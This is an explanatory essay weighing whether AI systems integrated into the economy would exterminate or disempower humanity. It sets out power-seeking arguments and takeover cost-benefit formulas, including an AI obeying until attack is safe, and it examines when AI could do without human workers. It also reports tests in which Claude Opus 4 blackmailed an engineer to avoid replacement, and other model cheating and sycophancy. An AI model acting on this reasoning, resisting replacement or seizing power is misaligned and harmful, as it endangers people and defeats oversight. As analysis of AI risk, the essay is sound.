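# Would AI systems integrated into the economy threaten human survival?

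## The claim and what it denies

AI systems already do paid work inside human firms, and many researchers expect them to do most of the world's work eventually. Some of those researchers fear that capable AIs with goals of their own would kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from people. A number of economists and AI writers think the killing, at least, is unlikely. They argue that an AI that can work, trade and grow rich inside the human economy would have little to gain from exterminating people, even if it cared nothing for them.

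Economic integration, in this debate, is the state in which AI systems do work, make transactions and depend on suppliers and customers inside the human economy, either as the property of firms or as holders of rights of their own. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, has made the fullest case that integration protects people. In July 2024 he set it out point by point in a comment beneath Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on when an AI would find it rational to seize power. With some additions from Barnett's other writing and from his allies, the argument comes to this:

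1. AIs will gain power gradually and in large numbers, so no single system will suddenly hold most of it.
2. Taking power by force is costly, and the attempt may fail.
3. Lawful work and trade serve almost any goal an AI might have.
4. AIs benefit from stable law as much as people do.
5. So AIs are unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if they are misaligned.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a system whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. Hardly anyone expects one to exist, but the example is useful because the system has no concern for people, so any reason it has to leave them alive must come from its circumstances.

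### How the premises work

The argument depends heavily on the premise that AIs will gain power gradually. The best-known case for doom concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, and it treats the crucial change as a sharp break. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate a time before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone, from a time after, when any attempt would succeed, so engineers get only one try. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer that a long continuum lies between a powerless agent and one that can easily conquer the world. They put Microsoft in the middle, because nobody could simply switch the company off but it cannot wipe out humanity. If AIs pass through that middle range, people can watch what goes wrong and correct it. The example shows that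 a middle range exists, but it gives little indication of how long AIs would stay there. Microsoft, unlike an AI, also consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help with a massacre.

The number of AIs matters as well as the pace. A single dominant AI would have to contend only with humans, while one AI among many would also have to contend with the others, including misaligned ones whose own plans a takeover would ruin. Barnett therefore expects any future war of conquest to be fought between coalitions that each include both AIs and humans, which he would call a very bad war rather than an AI takeover.

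Some optimists don't need this premise. Thompson (2025) grants some of the pessimists' strongest assumptions and still concludes, using an economic model, that a superintelligence would stop short of full predation. Where rival AIs compete, people can leave for one that treats them better. A monopolist AI has a stake in what humans produce, so it taxes them as a sensible autocrat would. An AI with no long-term stake still trades on credit, because people can withhold their future output. Human welfare is lower in each successive case, and the last two cases assume that human output is worth having, which is disputed.

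The premise about force concerns a comparison. Suppose an AI that attacks wins with probability $p$, gains $V$ if it wins and nothing if it loses, and pays $C$ for the fight either way. Suppose its lawful prospects are worth $L$. It attacks only if

$$pV - C > L, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{L + C}{V}.$$

With invented values of $V = 100$ for the prize and $C = 5$ for the losses from fighting, an AI whose lawful prospects are worth 60 needs a better than 65% chance of victory to gain by attacking. If its prospects are worth 95, it has no reason to attack even when it is sure to win. If they are worth only 1, it should attack at any chance above 6%. This is why Barnett thinks it is not enough to show that AIs could beat us. The prize must also exceed what they could gain peacefully by more than the losses from fighting.

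A superintelligence might push $p$ close to 1 and $C$ close to 0, which would leave the gap between $V$ and $L$ as the deciding factor. Barnett argues that this gap narrows too, since people too weak to resist are also too weak to be much of an obstacle. That is a fair point about people as a threat, but it does less to explain why an AI would pass up the land and energy they use.

Barnett again uses the paperclip maximiser as his example for trade. In the discussion beneath his *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he imagines one that may own property and sell its services. Fraud or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, which would stop it buying paperclips, so it does better by earning a wage and spending it. He allows an exception for an AI that wants to steal for its own sake, but thinks such goals are rare. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that although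 owning property gets the AI more paperclips than owning none, owning property while secretly breaking some other law may get it more still. Barnett had limited the example to an AI of roughly human ability, and at that level his argument seems to require only ordinary policing. The example doesn't show whether a superintelligence, which might expect never to be caught, would obey the law.

The premise about law goes back to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared planning for a future among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly wants neighbours who respect property. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they used with humans, people could live comfortably on their savings whatever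 the robots wanted. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have a motive to respect human property, because once a coalition of AIs has robbed the humans, each member has to wonder whether it is next.

### What the proponents do not say

Barnett disputes the inference that because AI agents are powerful and don't share our values, they will try to conquer us. Many writers on AI risk draw it from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Barnett thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict violence between people. His own values differ at least partly from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

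Erich Grunewald answered Barnett with the example of the Neanderthals. Attacking them had downsides for humans, they had strong reasons to fight back, and no single human controlled all the others, yet the Neanderthals died out, largely because of what humans did. Barnett conceded that a less capable population sometimes dies out beside a more capable one. He denies that this is the default outcome whenever the stronger side doesn't share the weaker side's values. This is a much narrower claim than "AI is safe", and he agreed in the same exchange that AI is risky.

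He also does not assume that AIs will be stupid, passive, kind or bad at coordinating. He expects unmodified humans to hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence, and he does not expect people to stay in charge. He thinks a peaceful transfer of power to AIs would not be very bad in itself.

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, fits this group more loosely. In *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen quotes Hanson's forecast of "lawful capitalism" among many competing AIs and calls it common sense. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions an investor could use. But in his July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen said only that strong AI will probably do more good than harm, amid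 messy clashes with governments. He did not argue there that AIs would respect human property.

### Four outcomes

People on both sides conflate four very different outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human being. In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power by force or fraud. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. In a fourth, milder outcome, people are richer than they are now but own a tiny share of all wealth.

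AIs could take over and keep people alive, and people could also die in large numbers without AIs seizing power. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Barnett, imagined AIs that gain control peacefully, decide that humans use too many resources, then reduce their rights and cull them by legitimate means until a small population remains in something like a nature reserve. Barnett said he basically agreed that people should try to avoid bad futures of this kind.

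People could own a tiny share of total wealth and still be richer than before. If their share fell from 100% to 0.1% while total wealth grew ten-thousandfold, they would be ten times richer. Barnett, in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), compares people in this position to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, whose dominance faded while many of its members prospered. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on the essay that the aristocrats lost their dominance because other people earned wages. AIs can be copied without limit, so competition might hold their pay at subsistence, and then it is hard to see how they would grow rich by lawful work.

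Barnett would not call a disempowerment peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until everyone died, or if they stole humanity's wealth. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that the absence of war doesn't show that people are safe. Predicting that a transfer of power will be lawful is also different from predicting that it will stay harmless afterwards.

### Tool, agent, owner

"Integrated into the economy" covers at least three arrangements. An AI can be a firm's tool, like its accounting software. It can be an agent that finds suppliers, agrees prices and places orders for an owner, who keeps the proceeds. Or it can itself be an owner, with a bank account and the power to sue.

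Hanson's 2023 argument works best for AIs that are tools. Firms and their customers choose how the AI behaves and bear most of the harm when it misbehaves, so they have good reason to test it. He declined to guess when AIs might turn from tools into conscious agents because he thought it would hardly affect his analysis. Barnett's analysis depends heavily on whether an AI is a tool or an owner. An AI that may keep its earnings can get what it wants peacefully, but he writes that one treated purely as a tool has strong incentives to disempower humans violently. The tool AI's $L$ in the inequality above is close to zero. His case is therefore partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and it doesn't support the same conclusion about AIs without rights, because it assumes that AIs have them.

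In late 2026 AI is mostly a tool and increasingly an agent. Barnett's argument depends most on AIs owning property themselves, which has not begun. When an AI sells a service, the revenue goes to a company. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, thought the coming decade might bring agents across the economy that carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight. Some employers already plan around such agents. Cowen described a job advertised by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for one person who would use AI agents to match the output of a whole think tank. He thought this was probably feasible already. He expects rebuilding institutions around AI to take well over two years, but less than the forty the United States needed to make good use of electricity.

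### What the claim depends on

The proponents differ over what would keep people safe. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi said that his version does not depend on AIs hiring humans. People could live entirely on income from property, and AIs would leave them alone to avoid upsetting capital markets. Thompson's last two cases, by contrast, require people to keep producing something.

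What would an AI gain by removing people rather than leaving them alone? How long will AIs need human workers to run power stations and chip factories, and after that, can people whose labour earns almost nothing live on what they own? If a peaceful deal would benefit both sides, could either trust the other to keep it as the balance of power shifts? AIs might value property law for themselves but find a way to exclude humans from it. Many AIs might restrain one another, or they might join forces. Even if Barnett is right about war, competition between firms and between states could take away people's ability to decide their own future without anyone attacking them.

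## Why an AI with its own goals might want humans out of the way

People who expect a misaligned AI to attack humanity usually start from a goal that has nothing to do with people, work out what would help an AI achieve it, and conclude that people would be in the way. They rarely suppose that the AI would hate anyone. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave one of the first careful versions of this argument in 2008, using the example of a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess.

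### From a goal to a rival

Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is turned off, so it would try to stop anyone from turning it off. More hardware would let it play more and better chess, so it would try to get hardware, along with the space, energy and matter that hardware needs. It would try to improve its own software because an improvement would help in every later game. It would also protect its goal, since changing the goal to checkers would mean less chess in the future. Nothing in the goal gives it a reason to care whether people get hurt, and Omohundro thought it would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

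Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced AIs of any design, "unless explicitly counteracted". So the argument is about an AI whose builders gave it a goal but did not manage to build in enough else to counteract these drives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. His orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make an AI kind. In his version of instrumental convergence, five things would help with most of those goals: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

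An AI with its own goals might want to remove humans both to take the resources they use and to stop them from interfering. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of π. Because the digits never run out, it could always use another computer. People occupy land, burn fuel and consist of atoms, all of which could be used for computers. They might also switch the AI off, or build a second AI that wants the same matter for something else.

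### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace examples with proofs. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and the optimal policy collects the most reward. One state can stand for shutdown, which the agent can enter but never leave.

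The method is to hold the world fixed and vary the rewards. In a simplified case, a very patient agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. For any ten different rewards, shutdown gets the highest one in a tenth of the possible ways to assign them to the states. In the other nine-tenths, the agent does best to keep running, although nobody assumed that it values survival.

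The paper also gives a measure of power. It averages how well an agent could do from a state $s$ over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward next period is worth today. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into something like an average per period. Suppose each state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

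Turner and colleagues prove that if the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, at least as many ways of shuffling rewards among states give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is also optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one. A related result applies to Pac-Man. For most ways of rewarding the game's configurations, a patient agent avoids being killed immediately by a ghost, even though most of those rewards have nothing to do with the usual score.

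*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves a result about survival and keeping options open, but it establishes much less about the effects on people. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking, as it defines the term, disempowers anyone else. The proofs also cover only optimal behaviour, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped that requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their version requires only that changing the objective redirects what the agent does, which is true of many imperfect decision-makers too. Turner has since written that he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

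The word "most" is also questionable, because it means most shuffles, all counted equally, and developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with an old lady crossing the street. Someone could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her.

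Thorstad also turns the theorems against their usual reading. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. If agents would in fact go in, the danger has an easy fix. If a sensible agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and not be drawn by their number, then the number of states was a poor guide to begin with. This objection to the counting argument seems right, but it weakens Omohundro's original point less, because energy and hardware help with many particular goals however one counts states.

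### If the goals were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts much of what Bostrom assumes but does not reach his conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could go is scored independently of the others. He then asks which choices Sia would probably make if it were perfectly rational.

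Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. For example, it is as likely to prefer calculating more digits of π as stopping to turn humanity into computers, since it might not want to take time away from its calculations. When there are three or more acts, one with predictable results is more likely to be Sia's first choice, and also more likely to be its last. The bias is small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being Sia's first choice. Nobody knows whether killing everyone would be the predictable option, given that people would respond.

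Gallow does find something close to Turner's result when Sia faces a series of choices. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Only one plan takes the first prize and a great many wait, so a Sia with randomly chosen desires will very probably wait. But he shows that preferring to have more choices is different from preferring to survive. If Sia must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that lets it choose again if it lives, it will tend to play roulette, all else equal. A world without people might also contain fewer choices, since agents force decisions on one another.

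Gallow largely confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, that an AI would often rather keep its desires than change them. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

How much this weakens the case for doom depends on what you think AIs will want. Gallow's typical Sia has no interest in having more of anything, because its scores follow no pattern. The goals people give to AIs do follow patterns. For example, more computers help with making money, curing diseases and proving theorems. But many of the goals people give to AIs are small. Gallow's example is an AI that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would only delay it. An AI with a large, open-ended goal is much more likely to seek resources than an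 AI in general, and no theorem shows which kind training will produce.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful to an AI, that an AI would pursue it, and that it would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for doom depends on the third claim, but most of the published support is for the first.

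### Why not just get rich?

Barnett's objections do not depend on the AI having any scruples. His reply that differing values seldom lead people to conquer one another has some economics behind it. People and firms all want resources, and the standard economic models treat strangers, companies and countries as having entirely different aims. Those models still mostly predict trade, because fighting destroys things that both sides could have divided. (Why the bargaining sometimes fails is a subject of its own.)

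AIs that outperform people at nearly everything could also become vastly richer than any human by lawfully selling their labour on an open market, without overthrowing the system that pays them. Barnett argues that a weak humanity is not worth removing. He says nobody thinks Jeff Bezos has an incentive to steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power. Similarly, hunter-gatherers hardly ever interfere with anyone's plans today, but if they controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

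The hunter-gatherer comparison is awkward for optimists. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and states, usually because someone wanted it. Grunewald's example of the Neanderthals raises the same difficulty.

Steven Byrnes has another objection to comparing AIs with people. He thinks human societies work largely because nearly all humans are strongly motivated to fit in, and so rarely look for profitable betrayals. An AI might have no such motive. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth if the people mismanaging their side of a contract fell ill and died, and that would have a 40% chance of getting caught if it made this happen. He thinks many AIs would consider that gamble rational.

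Barnett replied that people behave well mainly because deceit usually fails, and that culture has built up around that fact. As evidence, he pointed to students cheating with ChatGPT, which spread quickly once it worked. He expects schools to respond with supervised exams. But the example supports Byrnes at least as much, because it suggests that many people follow a rule only while someone can enforce it, and that enforcement lags behind new abilities. Schools can catch up with teenagers, but it is much less clear whether courts and police could catch up with AIs more capable than they are.

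### Obeying until it is safe to stop

Barnett's critics can therefore reply to the point about lawful enrichment that a misaligned AI would also work, trade and keep its contracts. For a long time that would be its best plan, and it would gain money and trust by following it. Once nobody could punish it, it would take the rest. On this view, decades of good behaviour would fit both theories.

Joe Carlsmith's framework for AI power-seeking sets out several prerequisites. An AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently, and include takeover among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period for takeover to be useful. An AI that only has to bring someone coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. Carlsmith thinks developers will build most of these features deliberately, since a good assistant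 needs them. He regards the argument for very long horizons as weak, because an AI can work to make money over the next year without caring what happens a billion years from now.

Finally, the incentives have to favour takeover. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $V$ the value of success to the AI, $F$ the value of failure, and $B$ the value of its best peaceful alternative. An AI that weighs these up attempts takeover if

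$$pV + (1-p)F > B, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{B - F}{V - F}.$$

This is the earlier comparison between the AI's prospects from attacking and from acting lawfully, except that $V$ and $F$ now include the losses from fighting. Failure can also be worse than getting nothing. The numbers below are invented, with $V = 100$ throughout.

| The AI's position | $F$ | $B$ | Takeover pays if $p$ is above |
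|---|---|---|---|
| Decent lawful prospects | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Excellent lawful prospects | 0 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Excellent prospects, and failure is a disaster | −100 | 90 | 0.95 |
| Facing permanent shutdown anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Economic integration raises $B$, because an AI with customers, savings and a reasonable expectation of still running next year has more to lose. Raising $B$ from 60 to 90 moves the threshold for attacking from 0.6 to 0.9. Growing capability raises $p$, the chance that an attack succeeds. If $p$ climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.95, the AI with $B = 60$ attacks when $p$ reaches 0.7, and the AI with $B = 90$ attacks when it reaches 0.95. In this simple version, integration delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

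That is a little unfair to Barnett, because capability also raises $B$, since a better worker earns more. If peaceful prospects rise to 99, even a 98% chance of victory isn't worth taking. The AI could still gain the difference between $V$ and $B$ by winning, which is largely whatever people still own and use. Whether it would fight for that depends on how much it values additional resources. Suppose it could lawfully obtain 60% of all resources. If it values every unit equally, as a paperclip maximiser does, $B$ is 60. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, $B$ is about 77. If 1% of the world's resources would satisfy it completely, $B$ equals $V$ and it would gain nothing by fighting.

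Bostrom argues that even an AI whose only goal is to make at least one paperclip might take over the world so that it could keep checking that it had really made one. Takeover would be only slightly better for the AI than leaving humans in peace, but a slight gain is reason enough if success is certain and trying has no downside. Carlsmith's main criticism of the classic argument is that it assumes just this, that AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is uncertain, the AI's choice also depends on how much it minds failing and how good its alternatives are, which writers on AI risk have seldom examined.

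The same arithmetic explains why an AI might obey only temporarily. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of success if it attacks today and expects a 95% chance later, but waiting reduces the value of victory by a tenth. With $F = 0$, attacking now is worth 50 and attacking later is worth $0.9 \times 95 = 85.5$, leaving aside what the AI earns in the meantime. An AI whose lawful prospects are worth 60 does best to behave well now and attack later, while one whose prospects are worth 90 does best to keep behaving well. The two would look the same from outside throughout the waiting period.

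Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may retrain or replace it, and a newer AI may overtake it. People can use the time too, and Carlsmith hopes that AIs too weak to take over could do much of the research needed to make stronger ones safe. He also thinks training could give an AI inhibitions about the lying and killing a takeover would involve, which would lower $V$. If the AI's distaste for these steps lowers $V$ from 100 to 70, then with $B = 60$ and $F = 0$ the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank would enter the formula in the same way. Carlsmith suspects that even rough training might be enough while an AI has only a few routes to power. The more routes it has, the more likely it is that one falls outside what the AI learned to avoid.

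### What current models do

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test of roughly the case in the bottom row of the table. Its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said the new system shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the test so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead its case to the people in charge.

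The high rate therefore came from a scenario designed to produce it, in which the model had no peaceful way to keep what it was trying to keep. That limits what the test can show about everyday use. The test is still relevant to Barnett's argument, which predicts trouble from AIs with no acceptable lawful option. It is more directly relevant to Omohundro's, because nobody had given the model survival as its final goal.

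Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the blackmail as one of six pieces of evidence for their view that training gives AIs strange drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. They also cite a hypothetical scenario, also from Anthropic, in which several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves; Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks; and a period when the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic abuse and called itself "MechaHitler". Their remaining examples are an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic and cases in which chatbots drove users to delusion or suicide.

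Barnett and colleagues read the same list as evidence for the opposite view. They see nothing alien in blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism, because humans do all of these things. They add that such conduct is rare. Millions of people use these systems every day, often with new tools and in situations that training didn't cover, and they hardly ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone.

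Barnett and his co-authors also reject the analogy Yudkowsky and Soares use to predict alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them with a liking for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, since someone raised in a culture that regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to think so too.

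The evolution analogy looks like weak support for a confident prediction. But showing that a model's bad behaviour is human-like is not very reassuring, because human motives such as ambition, fear of replacement and indifference to strangers would be enough to make a takeover seem worthwhile to an AI. Barnett has less reason than most to be reassured by the resemblance, since his case for peace rests on law and competition rather than good character.

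The rarity of misconduct is a better point, though it depends on the kind of misconduct. A chatbot that turns abusive in one conversation in a million is a problem for its developer to fix. A takeover would need many systems to act together, or one very powerful system to act once, and a low rate of minor misconduct is little evidence about the chance of either. Thorstad offers another kind of reassurance. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean, which earlier writers did not take for granted. It is weaker evidence about how they will act, since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in testing even though it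 could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour reveals very little, because developers trained the models until they produced it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be this suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they say, but the idea is silly without specific evidence. They call the doom theory unfalsifiable because its defenders fit every observation into it afterwards.

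The cookie example leaves out opportunity. A colleague could poison the office on any day, so years of harmless cookies are good evidence of goodwill. For today's models, $p$ is close to zero, and the calculation predicts that a rational AI will not attempt a takeover, whatever its goals. Both sides therefore expect AIs to behave peacefully now. That behavior can be evidence against the idea that AIs are recklessly hostile, but it is hardly any evidence against the idea that some would turn on people if they could be sure of winning.

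The view that AIs respond to incentives can be tested before any disaster. Barnett and his co-authors are right that a theory would be worthless as science if it predicted only good behaviour until then, but this one predicts that models will behave worse when they believe that they have little to lose or that misconduct would succeed. Experimenters can vary both conditions, and the blackmail test gave models reason to believe they had almost nothing to lose. Barnett's side also makes a testable prediction, that developers will find such faults in weaker systems and correct them version by version, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when its models became far more controllable. That record will carry over to stronger systems only if the corrections change what models do when an attack would succeed, and no developer has yet had a model in that position to test.

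## How far AI systems depend on human workers

If every human died tomorrow, AI systems would soon stop running because nobody would refuel the power stations or repair the power lines. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* adds more mundane failures: unpaid server bills, squirrels eating through fibre-optic cables, water in cellular radios and broken cooling fans. It argues that any AI clever enough to want to keep existing would also foresee this. So for now, even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a selfish reason to keep them alive, provided that it plans ahead and needs to keep running to achieve its goals.

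In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, defined the point at which this reason would disappear. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she described a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need chips, the industries that make and power them, and robots to maintain it all. AIs that killed all humans before reaching that point would not survive either.

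### From the power station to the chip

Electricity is the most urgent need, because a data centre stops when its power supply and backup generators fail. Computers already handle much of the moment-to-moment control of power stations, but people still deliver fuel, replace worn parts and repair lines after storms. People also build new generating capacity, which is slow work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) modelled a rush of investment after the arrival of AI that can do all human cognitive work. In the model, electricity generation still took about four years to double, because the industry is already large and expanding it takes a lot of capital.

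Maintaining the equipment in a data centre involves fiddly manual work, which people still do or supervise. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Techstrong.it reports that the robots still need human supervision and have trouble with speed, battery life and cluttered surroundings. Duke Capital Partners' *Data Center Operations Technician*, an advertisement for a job at xAI, describes a technician who is responsible for how quickly the company detects and repairs faults and who must be willing to come in for emergencies.

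Construction is also unevenly automated. One large cloud company used a drilling robot in ten phases of data-centre building, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) reports that it worked ten times as fast as human workers, with almost no errors. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes drilling concrete slabs as one of the most schedule-sensitive jobs on a site. But the robot does only that task, and people still do the rest. American projects are running late because of a shortage of electricians, plumbers, and heating and cooling technicians, according to ThinkSet (2026), a consultancy's magazine.

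Chipmaking may be the hardest work for AI systems to take over from people. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots and is much more doubtful that machines will soon do without people. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could rediscover it by trial and error. The incentive is strong because AI companies are already straining the capacity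 of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of their chips. Lee isn't sure that workers are what limits production.

Nobody knows how many people the whole system needs. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and would like someone to map the supply chain and track the number as it falls.

### Robots and researchers

Robots would have to replace most of the human workers that AI systems depend on, and few capable robots exist. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or marketing because the machines could do little useful work. Manufacturers make far more robotic arms, about 570,000 a year, but that output doubles only about every eight years.

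A shortage of parts would limit any sudden expansion of robot production. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate uses six planetary reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry takes any. If robots became useful enough at the end of 2027 to set off a huge surge in demand, Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 40,000 construction workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to staff them, so replacing human workers with robots would at first depend on human labour.

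AI systems have gone much further in AI research, where the work happens on a computer, but people remain important even there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's newest models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It reports that AI is taking over some parts of the work but that humans remain involved. OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

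METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, much of which Anthropic would not let METR publish. Its main result, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Depending on the analysis, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

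Even when AI speeds up a research team, the team still includes humans. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) comes closer to measuring how well AIs do research without them. Owen and Bye asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. AIs left without humans would have to do this sort of research on mines and turbines as well as software.

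### Running, repairing, building

An AI without people would immediately have to run the existing power stations and data centres. Within weeks or months, it would have to repair them as parts wore out. It could be years before too many of the old chips failed, but by then it would also have to build new chips, power stations and data centres.

If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year (an invented figure), the share still working after $n$ years would be $0.9^n$, or about half after six and a half years and about a third after ten. With no human customers, the AIs could use every surviving chip themselves. As Planned Obsolescence points out, they might also multiply for a while without new hardware by making their code more efficient. So an AI that could run and repair the system might gamble on learning to build it later.

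The ability to repair therefore matters more than a definition based on endless growth implies. The gamble is still not a good one, because repairs use up spare parts, which come from the same worldwide network of mines and factories that makes everything else. A power grid that lost most of its customers overnight might also collapse before anyone could adjust it. An AI that expected to be safe for another ten years would do better to wait, while one that expected its developers to replace it next month might not.

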